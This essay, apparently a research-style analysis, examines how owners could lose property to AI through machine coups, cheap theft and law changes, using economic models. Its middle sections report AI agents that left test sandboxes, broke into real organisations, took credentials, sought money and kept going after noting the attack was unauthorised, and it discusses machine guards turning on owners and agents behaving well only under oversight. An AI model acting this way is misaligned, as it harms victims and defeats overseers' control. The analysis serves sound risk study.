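A coup by machines would probably be worse for owners in general than a human coup. The shops that Idi Amin took from Ugandan Asians still belonged to humans afterwards, and his government needed a working economy that could support humans. Machines that seized power might not need one, and humans could end up owning nothing.

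A coup that people carry out with AI systems could end with the systems themselves in power. A plotter who uses AI systems to overthrow a government has to trust them just when other humans are least able to check them. If training has left the systems with goals other than his, the coup gives them an opportunity to take control. The two dangers therefore partly overlap, and a measure against one often helps against the other. For example, an audit that finds a model's hidden loyalty to its developer might also find hidden goals of the model's own.

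### What a loyal guard costs

Long before AI, rulers had to worry that their guards would turn on them, because an army strong enough to protect everyone's property is also strong enough to take it. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, point out that a government has to build an effective army and also control it.

One answer is to pay the guard enough that a coup isn't worth the risk. Suppose a guard protects wealth $W$, a coup would succeed with probability $p$, and a guard that tries and fails gets nothing. A yearly wage $w$, paid forever to a guard with discount factor $\delta$, is worth $w/(1-\delta)$. A coup is worth $pW$. The guard stays loyal if the first is at least as large as the second, which means

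$$w \geq (1-\delta)\,p\,W$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, a 50% chance of success and wealth of 1,000, the wage is 25 a year, or 2.5% of the wealth. The table shows how the wage varies.

| Guard's discount factor | Wage if a coup would succeed half the time | Wage if a coup is certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 10 |

Patient guards can be paid less because they put more value on future wages, while strong guards must be paid more. If a coup would be certain to succeed and the guard's discount factor is 0.95, the wage needed to prevent it is 5% of the wealth each year. If the wealth earns about 5%, the owners keep legal ownership but the guard gets all the income.

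Human coup plotters have had a roughly even chance of success. *Civilian control of the military in Tanzania and Zambia* (Lindemann, 2010) cites a count of 80 successful and 108 failed coups in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001, a success rate of 43%. In each case somebody thought an attempt was worth making, so the rate for a randomly chosen army on a randomly chosen day would be lower. A machine police force much stronger than any human opposition could have a much higher chance of success.

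Acemoglu and colleagues derive a similar wage, but in their model a coup pays off only from the following year, and soldiers who fail go back to ordinary work. If soldiers would get $m$ a year under military rule and $a$ a year as ordinary workers, the required wage is

$$w = \delta\,[\,p\,m + (1-p)\,a\,]$$

A stock of 1,000 is worth the same as 50 a year forever at a discount factor of 0.95, so we set $m = 50$. If $a$ is 10 and the chance of success is still a half, the wage is 28.5, which is higher than before because failure is less bad.

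That wage is enough only if soldiers expect to keep getting it. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a new democracy that inherits a strong army from an old regime. The democracy has no use for the army and will disband it as soon as it can. The soldiers know this, so promises of future pay are worthless to them, and the government has to buy their loyalty with one payment of at least

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,p\,(m-a)$$

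With the same numbers, this comes to 380. But the government can raise at most 50 a year, the same amount the soldiers could raise themselves, so it can't afford to prevent the coup unless its chance of success is below about 7%.

This is discouraging for any plan to rely on powerful machine guards for a few dangerous years and then switch them off. If the machines want to keep running, or have other goals that they can't pursue once they are off, they are like soldiers who expect to be disbanded. Even honest promises to treat them well until then wouldn't solve the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a foreign threat helps, because citizens who need an army for defence have a reason to keep paying it. Similarly, a promise to keep machine police running could be believable if humans still needed them to catch machine thieves.

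### How paying for protection makes the protector richer

Suppose the guard is paid 2.5% of human wealth each year and saves all of it, and that its savings grow as fast as everyone else's. The human share of all wealth then halves in about 27 years, even though the guard stays loyal and no one breaks a law.

The guard's savings may make it cheaper to keep loyal, however. Suppose it would forfeit savings $S$ if a coup failed. The required wage is then

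$$w \geq (1-\delta)\,[\,p\,W - (1-p)\,S\,]$$

If the guard has savings of 200, its wage falls from 25 to 20. If owners adjust the wage every year as the guard gets richer, humans have about 63% of all wealth after 27 years. Their share eventually levels off at half, because a guard that owns as much as it protects has too much to lose to risk a coup. This works only if somebody could confiscate the savings after a failed coup, and it doesn't help against a guard that is certain to win.

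Instead of money, the guard might want computing power or a say in who commands it. Giving it that say is more dangerous, because a later coup would be more likely to succeed, and so the guard could demand a higher wage the next year.

### When training replaces pay

If developers can train an AI system to want to protect property owners, they don't have to pay it a wage. This would be a big improvement on hiring soldiers. Developers could also test the system in ways no general would accept, such as offering a thousand copies of it a chance to join a fake coup.

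But trained loyalty can fail across a whole army at once. If one human soldier in a hundred would join a coup, a plotter can count on 1% of the army, and the other 99% will probably stop him. If the whole army runs on one model, and there is a 1% chance that training has left that model disloyal, there is a 1% chance that the whole army is disloyal. Testing more copies doesn't help much if the model can tell a fake coup from a real one.

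Training the guards also gives power to whoever does it. Owners who used to worry about their soldiers would now worry about the developer, its engineers and anyone who could tamper with its computers. If only one company could supply reliable guards, it could charge almost as much as owners would lose without them. Owners would spend some of their savings on wages on that company's fees, and some on inspectors to make sure it has trained the guards to obey the law and not its chief executive.

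### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AI agents to do what the Korean soldiers did. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for them. They would require this of agents used in government and other high-stakes settings. The agents would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

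Their main reason for building obedience to law into the agent is that punishment after the fact works badly against a government. Legal immunity protects many officials from lawsuits, a president can pardon his helpers, and an AI agent that simply does what its user intends does not fear prison or a congressional hearing. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that more than forty scholars disagreed about how well liability would restrain private users of AI, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

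For this to work, an agent needs to recognise an unlawful order. In older proposals, programmers would translate a few laws into code, but current models can read statutes directly. According to the workshop's report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

The proposal's main weakness as a defence against coups seems to be that exam performance doesn't settle who decides what the law is when officials disagree. People who seize power often claim to be acting legally. Yoon said that the constitution allowed him to declare martial law. In 1832 a law-following agent in Georgia would have had to choose between the state's statutes and a Supreme Court ruling that the president would not enforce. Designers could tell agents to follow the courts, but then a plotter would try to replace the judges first. *Superintelligence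 and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that AI agents will probably help to write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern them, so an agent could obey the law perfectly after playing a large part in deciding what it required.

A narrower rule may be enough for the worst cases. If agents refused to use force against legislators or judges, or to keep a leader in office after his term ends, they would make most coups harder without having to resolve every legal dispute.

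O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them government power. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of this is workable but doubts the technical side, because an agent might comply during testing and stop once oversight weakens. The same worry applies to any loyalty an agent is trained to have.

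Even if developers can build agents that refuse unlawful orders, a government may not want them. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted permission for every lawful use, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court. The dispute shows that a military customer may resist leaving any decision about refusals to the supplier. However, it was about a supplier's own limits on lawful uses, so the department might still accept agents that refuse only unlawful orders.

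### Dividing the command

The other remedy is to make sure that no person or model controls enough force to win. Suppose a country has five separate machine forces and a coup needs three of them. If each has an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance that at least three join is less than 1%. Dividing the command also lowers the guards' wage. In the first wage formula, cutting a coup's chance of success from 50% to 10% cuts the wage from 25 to 5.

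Rulers have long divided human armies in this way, setting up national guards and presidential regiments to balance the regular forces. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who did so, but that setting up a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, probably because existing officers resented it. A state that plans to divide its machine forces would do better to divide them from the start than after one has become dominant.

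The main weakness of divided command is that the forces may not be independent. If all five run on the same model and it has a 10% chance of being disloyal, the chance of a coup is 10%, however many commanders there are. Different models might still share a flaw because their developers used similar training methods, or because one model helped to train another. The models might also reach an agreement that no human could understand. Keeping them from communicating would make this harder, but it would also make police forces worse at catching criminals, who could still communicate with each other.

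## Small-scale theft, fraud and intrusion

Splitting the machine police into several forces makes a coup harder but does little to prevent ordinary theft. A thief doesn't need to control the police if they never notice the theft or decide it isn't worth their time. Owners can therefore gradually lose their property even while the government stays in place and the law still favours them. How fast this happens depends on how often theft is profitable.

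### When stealing pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice with costs and benefits. In the simplest version of his rule, a theft pays if the gain $g$ is larger than the chance of punishment $p$ times the penalty $f$:

$$g > p f$$

Suppose a thief can take $500 and the fine is $5,000. With a 5% chance of being fined, his expected fine is $250, so the theft is profitable on average. A 20% chance raises the expected fine to $1,000, which is more than he would take. This calculation counts only money, and many people who could profit from theft still don't steal.

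The penalty also has to matter to whoever is deciding whether to steal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the threat of personal punishment wouldn't deter a group of digital minds that were all willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. A state might instead have to stop the group from achieving its goal, or punish whoever created the group. If the police delete one copy caught stealing but a thousand other copies keep the money, the theft has still helped the group.

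This version of the rule leaves out what it costs to try. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and costs $c$, and $p$ is now the chance of punishment per attempt, stealing pays when

$$s g > c + p f$$

An attack that works once in a thousand attempts and brings in $500 when it does earns an average of $0.50 per attempt. If each attempt takes $20 of a person's time, the attack loses money, so nobody bothers. It becomes profitable if software can make each attempt for $0.02, even though the attacker is no more skilful than before.

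Many ordinary defences rely on the attacker's time being expensive. Suppose each attempt costs $0.02 and one in 1,000 succeeds, stealing $500, so an attempt brings in $0.50 on average. A security measure that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks reduces this to $0.05, which is still more than an attempt costs. The owner has to stop more than 96% of them to make attacking unprofitable. For punishment alone to deter these thefts, the penalty has to exceed $48,000 if the police punish one successful theft in a hundred, or one attempt in 100,000.

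### Losses too small to pursue

If a lawsuit costs $2,000, a victim who has lost $500 and cares only about the money won't sue. Thompson's zinc producers faced the same kind of choice, but a thief can also create this situation deliberately by stealing a little from each of many people. If he takes $500 from each of 10,000 people, he has $5 million and none of them has a reason to sue. A $200,000 investigation would be well worth it for the victims as a group, but first someone has to notice that the thefts have a common source.

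Becker's theory implies that even a well-run police force should let some thefts go. He thought a society should minimise the sum of the harm from crime and the cost of fighting it, and past some point catching one more thief costs more than the harm he does. That is tolerable when thieves are few and clumsy. A more capable agent might work out how small a theft must be for the police not to investigate, and keep every theft just below that size.

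### Measuring the loss rate

To calculate a group's loss rate, let $T$ be the amount that others take from it during the year by theft, fraud or unfavourable law, $R$ the amount it recovers and $W$ its wealth at the start. The rate is then

$$\ell = \frac{T - R}{W}$$

A group with $1 million that loses $30,000 and recovers $10,000 has a loss rate of 2%.

The result depends on which group we measure. Theft between humans doesn't count towards the loss rate of humans as a whole, but property taken by machines, or by people acting for them, does. The formula also leaves out the cost of prevention. Owners who spend 1.5% of their wealth a year on guards and audits to keep the loss rate at 0.5% are no better off than owners who lose 2% and spend nothing.

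For the United States, part of $T$ can be estimated from reports of online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the trade site PPC Land, people reported losses of $20.877 billion for 2025 in 1,008,597 complaints. American households own roughly $180 trillion, so the reported loss rate is about 0.012% a year. If victims reported only a tenth of what they lost, the actual rate would still be about 0.12%.

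However, these losses rose by 26% in a year. If they kept growing at that pace while household wealth grew by 5% a year, annual losses would reach 2% of household wealth in about 28 years. This isn't a forecast, and some of the rise may come from people reporting more. But losses that are negligible today could matter within the lifetime of current property owners.

### People stealing with AI

IC3's figures for 2025 were the first to count AI separately. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. Criminals don't need AI for most fraud. Most of the AI-linked losses came from investment fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud was linked to AI. The other large categories are business email compromise, in which criminals pose as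 a supplier or colleague to redirect payments ($3 billion), and fake technical support ($2.1 billion).

The FBI said its AI figures might be too low. Victims often can't tell whether software wrote the messages that fooled them or produced the voice on the phone. But some of the frauds reported as involving AI might have succeeded without it. Total losses grew by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all the AI-linked losses and there had been none the year before, it would account for only about a fifth of that growth.

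The AI-linked complaints averaged about $40,000 each, roughly twice the overall average. These losses don't look like the many tiny thefts that become possible when each attempt costs little. But the statistics would probably miss such thefts even if they were common, because a person who loses $5 is unlikely to file a complaint with the FBI.

Older people lost the most. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that those aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024. That total includes $352 million of the AI-linked losses. People in their 30s and 40s lost $4.6 billion. As far as anyone knows, almost all of the money went to other humans rather than to machines.

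### Tests on simulated money

Experiments give a better idea of what AI systems could steal by themselves. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, ten AI models attacked simulated copies of 405 smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. Thieves had robbed the real contracts between 2020 and 2025. Between them, the models robbed 207 of the copies, taking about $550 million in simulated money.

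The models' training data might have included accounts of some of the original thefts, so the researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after that data ended. Three of the models took a total of $4.6 million from these contracts.

They also ran two models on 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two that it could steal from, for a total of $3,694. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The success rate was about 0.07% and the average theft was $1,847, so each attempt brought in about $1.30 on average, 8 cents more than it cost. At half the cost per attempt, the profit would have been 69 cents, about nine times as large.

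Smart contracts are unusually easy to rob, though, because anyone can usually inspect what they hold and no bank can reverse a payment. An AI system that makes a profit of 8 cents by robbing a smart contract might lose money on every attempt against a pension fund. But the study used models from 2025, and both falling prices and better models would make theft more profitable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

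In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't yet know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual refusals reduced, and the agents had broken in to look for the answers to the test.

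According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and many credentials, including some for Hugging Face's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data to a public page and used four accounts on four other services, one of them to store data. None of this improved their test scores, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed and had misjudged how OpenAI's test would mark it.

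Hugging Face still had its data afterwards, but in Barzel's terms it had lost some of its power to exclude others. It also had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it reported the break-in to the police. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI shut down the research model that was mainly responsible and helped Hugging Face investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, some OpenAI staff had seen one agent getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The people who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't understood how serious this was.

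### Three intrusions at Anthropic, and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment with it. The models mostly treated the organisations they reached as part of the exercise.

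- Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from one company and access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

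Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. It wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although both it and Irregular could have caught the problem earlier.

The agent in the Medicare case obtained less, but the case had larger political effects. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved non-public material, which ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

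The Australian government was angrier about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach than about the data involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It sent the report to an email address meant for tips from the public, and the agency that runs Medicare took almost 36 hours to start work on it.

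Nobody has been punished for the Medicare intrusion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian press report, states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but criminal law is hard to apply to an act that no human chose. The government's review recommended considering a new offence of failing to prevent such acts, which would put the penalty on the company.

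In November the government accepted the review's recommendations. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to require AI companies to report incidents and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome such a requirement, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. In Becker's rule, $p$ is close to zero if only the company responsible knows about an intrusion and it does not have to tell anyone.

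### Whether any AI system was stealing for itself

The AI agents in these cases were trying to complete tasks that their developers had given them, and none took property to keep or to spend on its own purposes. Anthropic reported no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, but it was judging its own models. It was arranging for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, to review the incidents.

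Some of the agents did seek resources along the way. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to set up an account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, but all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it tried to earn the money or steal it. The OpenAI agents used other people's accounts and ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some of them stopped working on their assigned problem to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the other agents.

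These incidents are roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. They are also better evidence about whether AI models have scruples than GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad's question about curing cancer, because the systems they targeted were real, but the evidence is mixed. One of Anthropic's three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. One of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but then gave reaching its goal as a reason to continue.

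All of these models were running without some of the safeguards that released products have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The cases therefore show what models can do without those safeguards, but not how often released products would do the same. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and whoever runs them can leave out the safeguards.

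### Machine policing

Cheap machine labour helps the police as well as thieves. Nobody will spend $2,000 investigating a $500 theft, but if a machine can do it for $20, even quite small thefts are worth pursuing. Thieves can then no longer avoid investigation by keeping each theft small.

Hugging Face's response shows how this might work. Software using a language model detected the intrusion in the company's routine security records. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

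Policing machines closely could mean inspecting many private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was going on, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so owners could check what it did. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of encryption might make some things easier to hide.

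In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that one organisation controls from agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them all. An organisation acting alone can do less and less about agents on the open internet, so protection depends on shared rules and public infrastructure. Although a victim can now detect theft by an agent within hours, there may be no one to report it to who could stop it.

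### Insurance, bonds and tracing payments

Insurance spreads losses but doesn't by itself reduce them. If a million people each have a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and can charge each of them $10 plus its costs. The loss rate falls only if the insurer makes its customers take better precautions.

Theft by software is hard to insure because many victims may have the same weakness. Bostrom and Shulman think that much of the expected damage from cyberattacks could come from rare attacks that hit many targets at once. Suppose an insurer covers a million customers who all rely on the same program, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody uses it to steal $10,000 from every one of them. The average yearly loss is $10 million, but the insurer would owe $10 billion after such an attack and couldn't pay.

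A bond is a deposit that the operator of an AI agent forfeits if the agent steals. Suppose each theft brings in $500 and has a 5% chance of leading to forfeiture. The agent will steal about $10,000 on average by the time it is caught, so the bond has to be larger than that. If the chance is 0.1%, the bond has to exceed $500,000, which most honest small businesses couldn't afford to tie up. A criminal wouldn't post a bond at all, so banks and websites would have to refuse to deal with agents that lacked one. Some proposals would have the AI system own the deposit instead of the operator, which requires giving the system some form of legal personhood.

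Tracing works if someone acts before the money moves on. An IC3 team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers froze $679 million in 2025, a 58% success rate in the cases it handled. This helped those victims, but it was only about 3% of all reported losses. Warning people earlier may do more. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes an FBI operation that has contacted more than 8,000 people while criminals were still defrauding them. The FBI estimates that this saved over $500 million, or more than $60,000 per person.

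An AI system with stolen money would eventually have to spend it, and sellers of chips and electricity could check where the money came from. These checks wouldn't catch a system that took computing power directly, as the agents did when they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

### Capturing a digital economy intact

So far the thefts have been small compared with what the victims owned. Bostrom and Shulman give a reason they might grow. An attacker who massacres a country's people destroys its production, but if digital minds and robots do the work, an attacker can capture the production by hacking or replacing the minds and leaving the hardware intact.

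Suppose a robot factory is worth $100 million, and an attack on it costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of success. If the attacker has to bomb the factory and can salvage only $10 million from the ruins, the expected return is $3 million, which is less than the attack costs. If a successful attack leaves $95 million intact, the expected return is $28.5 million, which is well above the cost. The stationary bandit in Olson's story spared the villagers because he needed them to plant next year's crop. Someone who seizes a robot factory gets the workforce too, so they don't need the previous owner.

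Some digital wealth is even easier to take. Bostrom and Shulman note that a state's wealth might consist largely of software, which an attacker could copy in a single theft. The state would still have the original, but it would earn much less from it once someone else was selling the same software.

This makes a low loss rate less reassuring. If a group loses 0.01% of its property a year for twenty years and then 30% in one attack the next year, its average annual loss is about 1.4%. Anyone who measured the rate during the first twenty years would have thought the group's property almost perfectly safe.

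### Whether attack or defence gains more

AI could favour defenders in the long run, because they can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, see internal records that an attacker has to guess at, and protect every user with a single fix. But a fix works only after people install it. HeadTopics quotes Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if that is only roughly right, many organisations respond too slowly. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw in the Medicare portal after OpenAI told it where to look.

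In the 2026 incidents, the attackers mostly had the advantage, though not equally everywhere. Hugging Face, which had skilled staff and its own AI systems, noticed and stopped the intrusion within days. The registry where Mythos 5 published its harmful package removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, even though the models had used only basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Ordinary precautions might have kept the models out, so much of the attackers' advantage probably comes from neglect.

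Better software would do less for the victims of investment fraud, who make the payments themselves. A retired person with savings and no security staff is more like the organisations that noticed nothing than like Hugging Face. Many human owners are in that position, and they will probably be the first to fall behind machine thieves, unless banks or governments give them machine protection about as good as large companies buy.

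## Changing the law to move property

Guards and audits can't protect an owner from her own legislature. If lawmakers double the tax on her house, the courts and police that protected it from burglars will help collect the money. A stronger agent that takes property this way only needs enough lawmakers to vote for the change, and doesn't have to defeat the enforcer, as in a coup, or hide from it, as in theft.

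### How wealth can move while every title stays in place

Lawmakers could take much of a person's wealth without cancelling her title to any of it. Suppose she owns a farm, some savings and a tenth of a small company. If her land earns 4% of its price each year and a new annual tax takes 3% of its market price, buyers who still want to earn 4% will pay about 43% less for it. If her savings earn no interest and prices rise by 10% a year, the savings will buy about half as much after seven years. If a change in company law lets the directors double the number of shares and sell the new ones to their friends for almost nothing, her stake falls from a tenth to a twentieth.

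Governments have used inflation in this way on a large scale. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2011) estimated that in the decades after 1945, interest rates below inflation reduced the real debts of the American and British governments by an average of 3–4% of national income a year, even though the lenders still held their bonds.

Licences and zoning can have similar effects. In 2014 a New York taxi medallion, the permit to run a yellow cab, cost more than $1 million. Regulators let companies like Uber compete without medallions, and by 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000, although the city hadn't confiscated any. In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later a new state law barred him from building houses on them. Lawmakers can also restrict who may own things. A 1913 California law barred immigrants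 ineligible for citizenship, most of them Japanese, from buying farmland.

A law can favour machines without mentioning them. Kolt warns that AI agents could write standards of care that people can't meet, such as a duty to watch for an enormous number of risks. If a licence to farm depended on meeting such a standard, human farmers would have to hire a machine or sell their farms to someone who had one.

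The concern here is laws whose main purpose is to enrich whoever pushed for them. Most taxes and zoning rules aren't robbery, and taxes pay for the police who protect the farm.

### Why lawmakers pass bills that do more harm than good

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. When a law brings large gains to a few people, each of them has a good reason to lobby for it. If the costs are spread over millions, each person loses too little to bother objecting and hopes that somebody else will. American limits on sugar imports are a standard example. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that they cost consumers $2.5–3.5 billion a year, or about $10 per person, while a few thousand farms share much of the gain.

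In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for trucks where more farmers owned them, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances.

Grossman and Helpman (1994) turned this kind of bargain into a model in *Protection for Sale*. Their government cares about the contributions it receives, $C$, and about the welfare of the whole population, $W$, to which it gives a weight $a$:

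$$G = C + aW$$

Suppose a bill gives one group 100 and costs another group 120, so total welfare falls by 20. If only the gainers lobby, they will pay up to 100 for the bill, and the government passes it if

$$100 \geq 20a$$

which means that $a$ is at most 5. The gainers don't have to pay the full 100, because $20a$ is enough to make up for the harm the government cares about. With $a = 1$, they pay 20 and get 100. This may be part of the reason why companies often spend so little on lobbying compared with what they stand to gain.

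If the losers lobby too, they will pay up to 120 to stop the bill. The gainers can't match that, so the bill fails whatever the value of $a$. Usually only some of the losers are organised, and the outcome depends on how many.

| Share of the losses that organised groups bear | Highest $a$ at which the bill passes |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A quarter | 3.5 |
| Half | 2 |
| Three-quarters | 0.5 |
| All | It never passes |

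Real governments may care far more about welfare than these numbers suggest. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade barriers and estimated $a$ at roughly 50 to 70. A government with $a = 50$ would reject the bill above even if none of the losers lobbied. But it would pass a bill that gave the gainers 100 and cost everyone else 102, because $W$ is a total and hardly changes when wealth moves between people. So a government that cares a lot about total welfare still gives owners little protection from a transfer that wastes almost nothing, and a very capable lobbyist might be good at designing such transfers.

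Whether the bill passes also depends on whose welfare the government counts. If those who gain are machines and the government counts only humans, $W$ falls by 120 instead of 20, and the bill passes only if $a$ is below about 0.83.

### How much better machines could be at persuasion

Lobbyists have to win over lawmakers or the voters who choose them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems persuade people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

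| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The models seem to have beaten them by writing much more. The average AI reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with a larger number of checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were bad at noticing which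 ones were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

Most of this had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

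These results are strong evidence about text chats with paid volunteers but weaker evidence about legislation, because lawmakers have staff, hear from opponents and can end the conversation. Still, an effect that fades within months may be large on the day of a vote, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

### Drafting bills and imitating the public

Some lawmakers already let AI systems draft legislation. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a bill that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed the bill told his colleagues only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it, because he thought they would otherwise have refused to vote on it. The bill shifted a small expense from residents to the city and was apparently popular. Kolt notes that the United Arab Emirates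 has announced plans to use AI in drafting national laws, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans something similar for its regulations.

Someone drafting a law can move a lot of wealth with a definition or an exemption that few people read. In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) expects a superintelligent lawyer to find unknown loopholes in statutes the way hackers find unknown flaws in software. The US tax code would be an obvious place to look, because it is too long for most people to read. AI reviewers could search a bill for loopholes before it passed, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have the better AI.

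Software can also make a few people look like millions. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. Campaigns funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed the repeal submitted 7.7 million. None of this required a language model, but many of the comments repeated the same wording, which made them easier to detect.

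Newer software doesn't have this weakness. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on an Idaho health insurance proposal. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and he later withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than chance. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by people and some by the language model GPT-3. The response rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower.

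Officials aren't supposed to count public comments on a proposed rule as votes, so a flood of fake comments probably does more damage by hiding real objections than by distorting the count. If officials respond by ignoring all comments, owners lose one of the few cheap ways to object to a rule that costs them money.

Cheap machine labour might also solve the problem Olson described. If a bill costs each of 100 million people $1.20, none of them will spend an hour fighting it. But an AI assistant could read every bill, work out what each one would cost its user and object for a cent or so. In the model above, organising half the losers reduces from 5 to 2 the highest weight at which the bill passes. Whether this works depends on who controls the assistants. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive models could decide which positions the models will argue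 for, so a company that stood to gain from a bill might supply the assistants meant to oppose it.

### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

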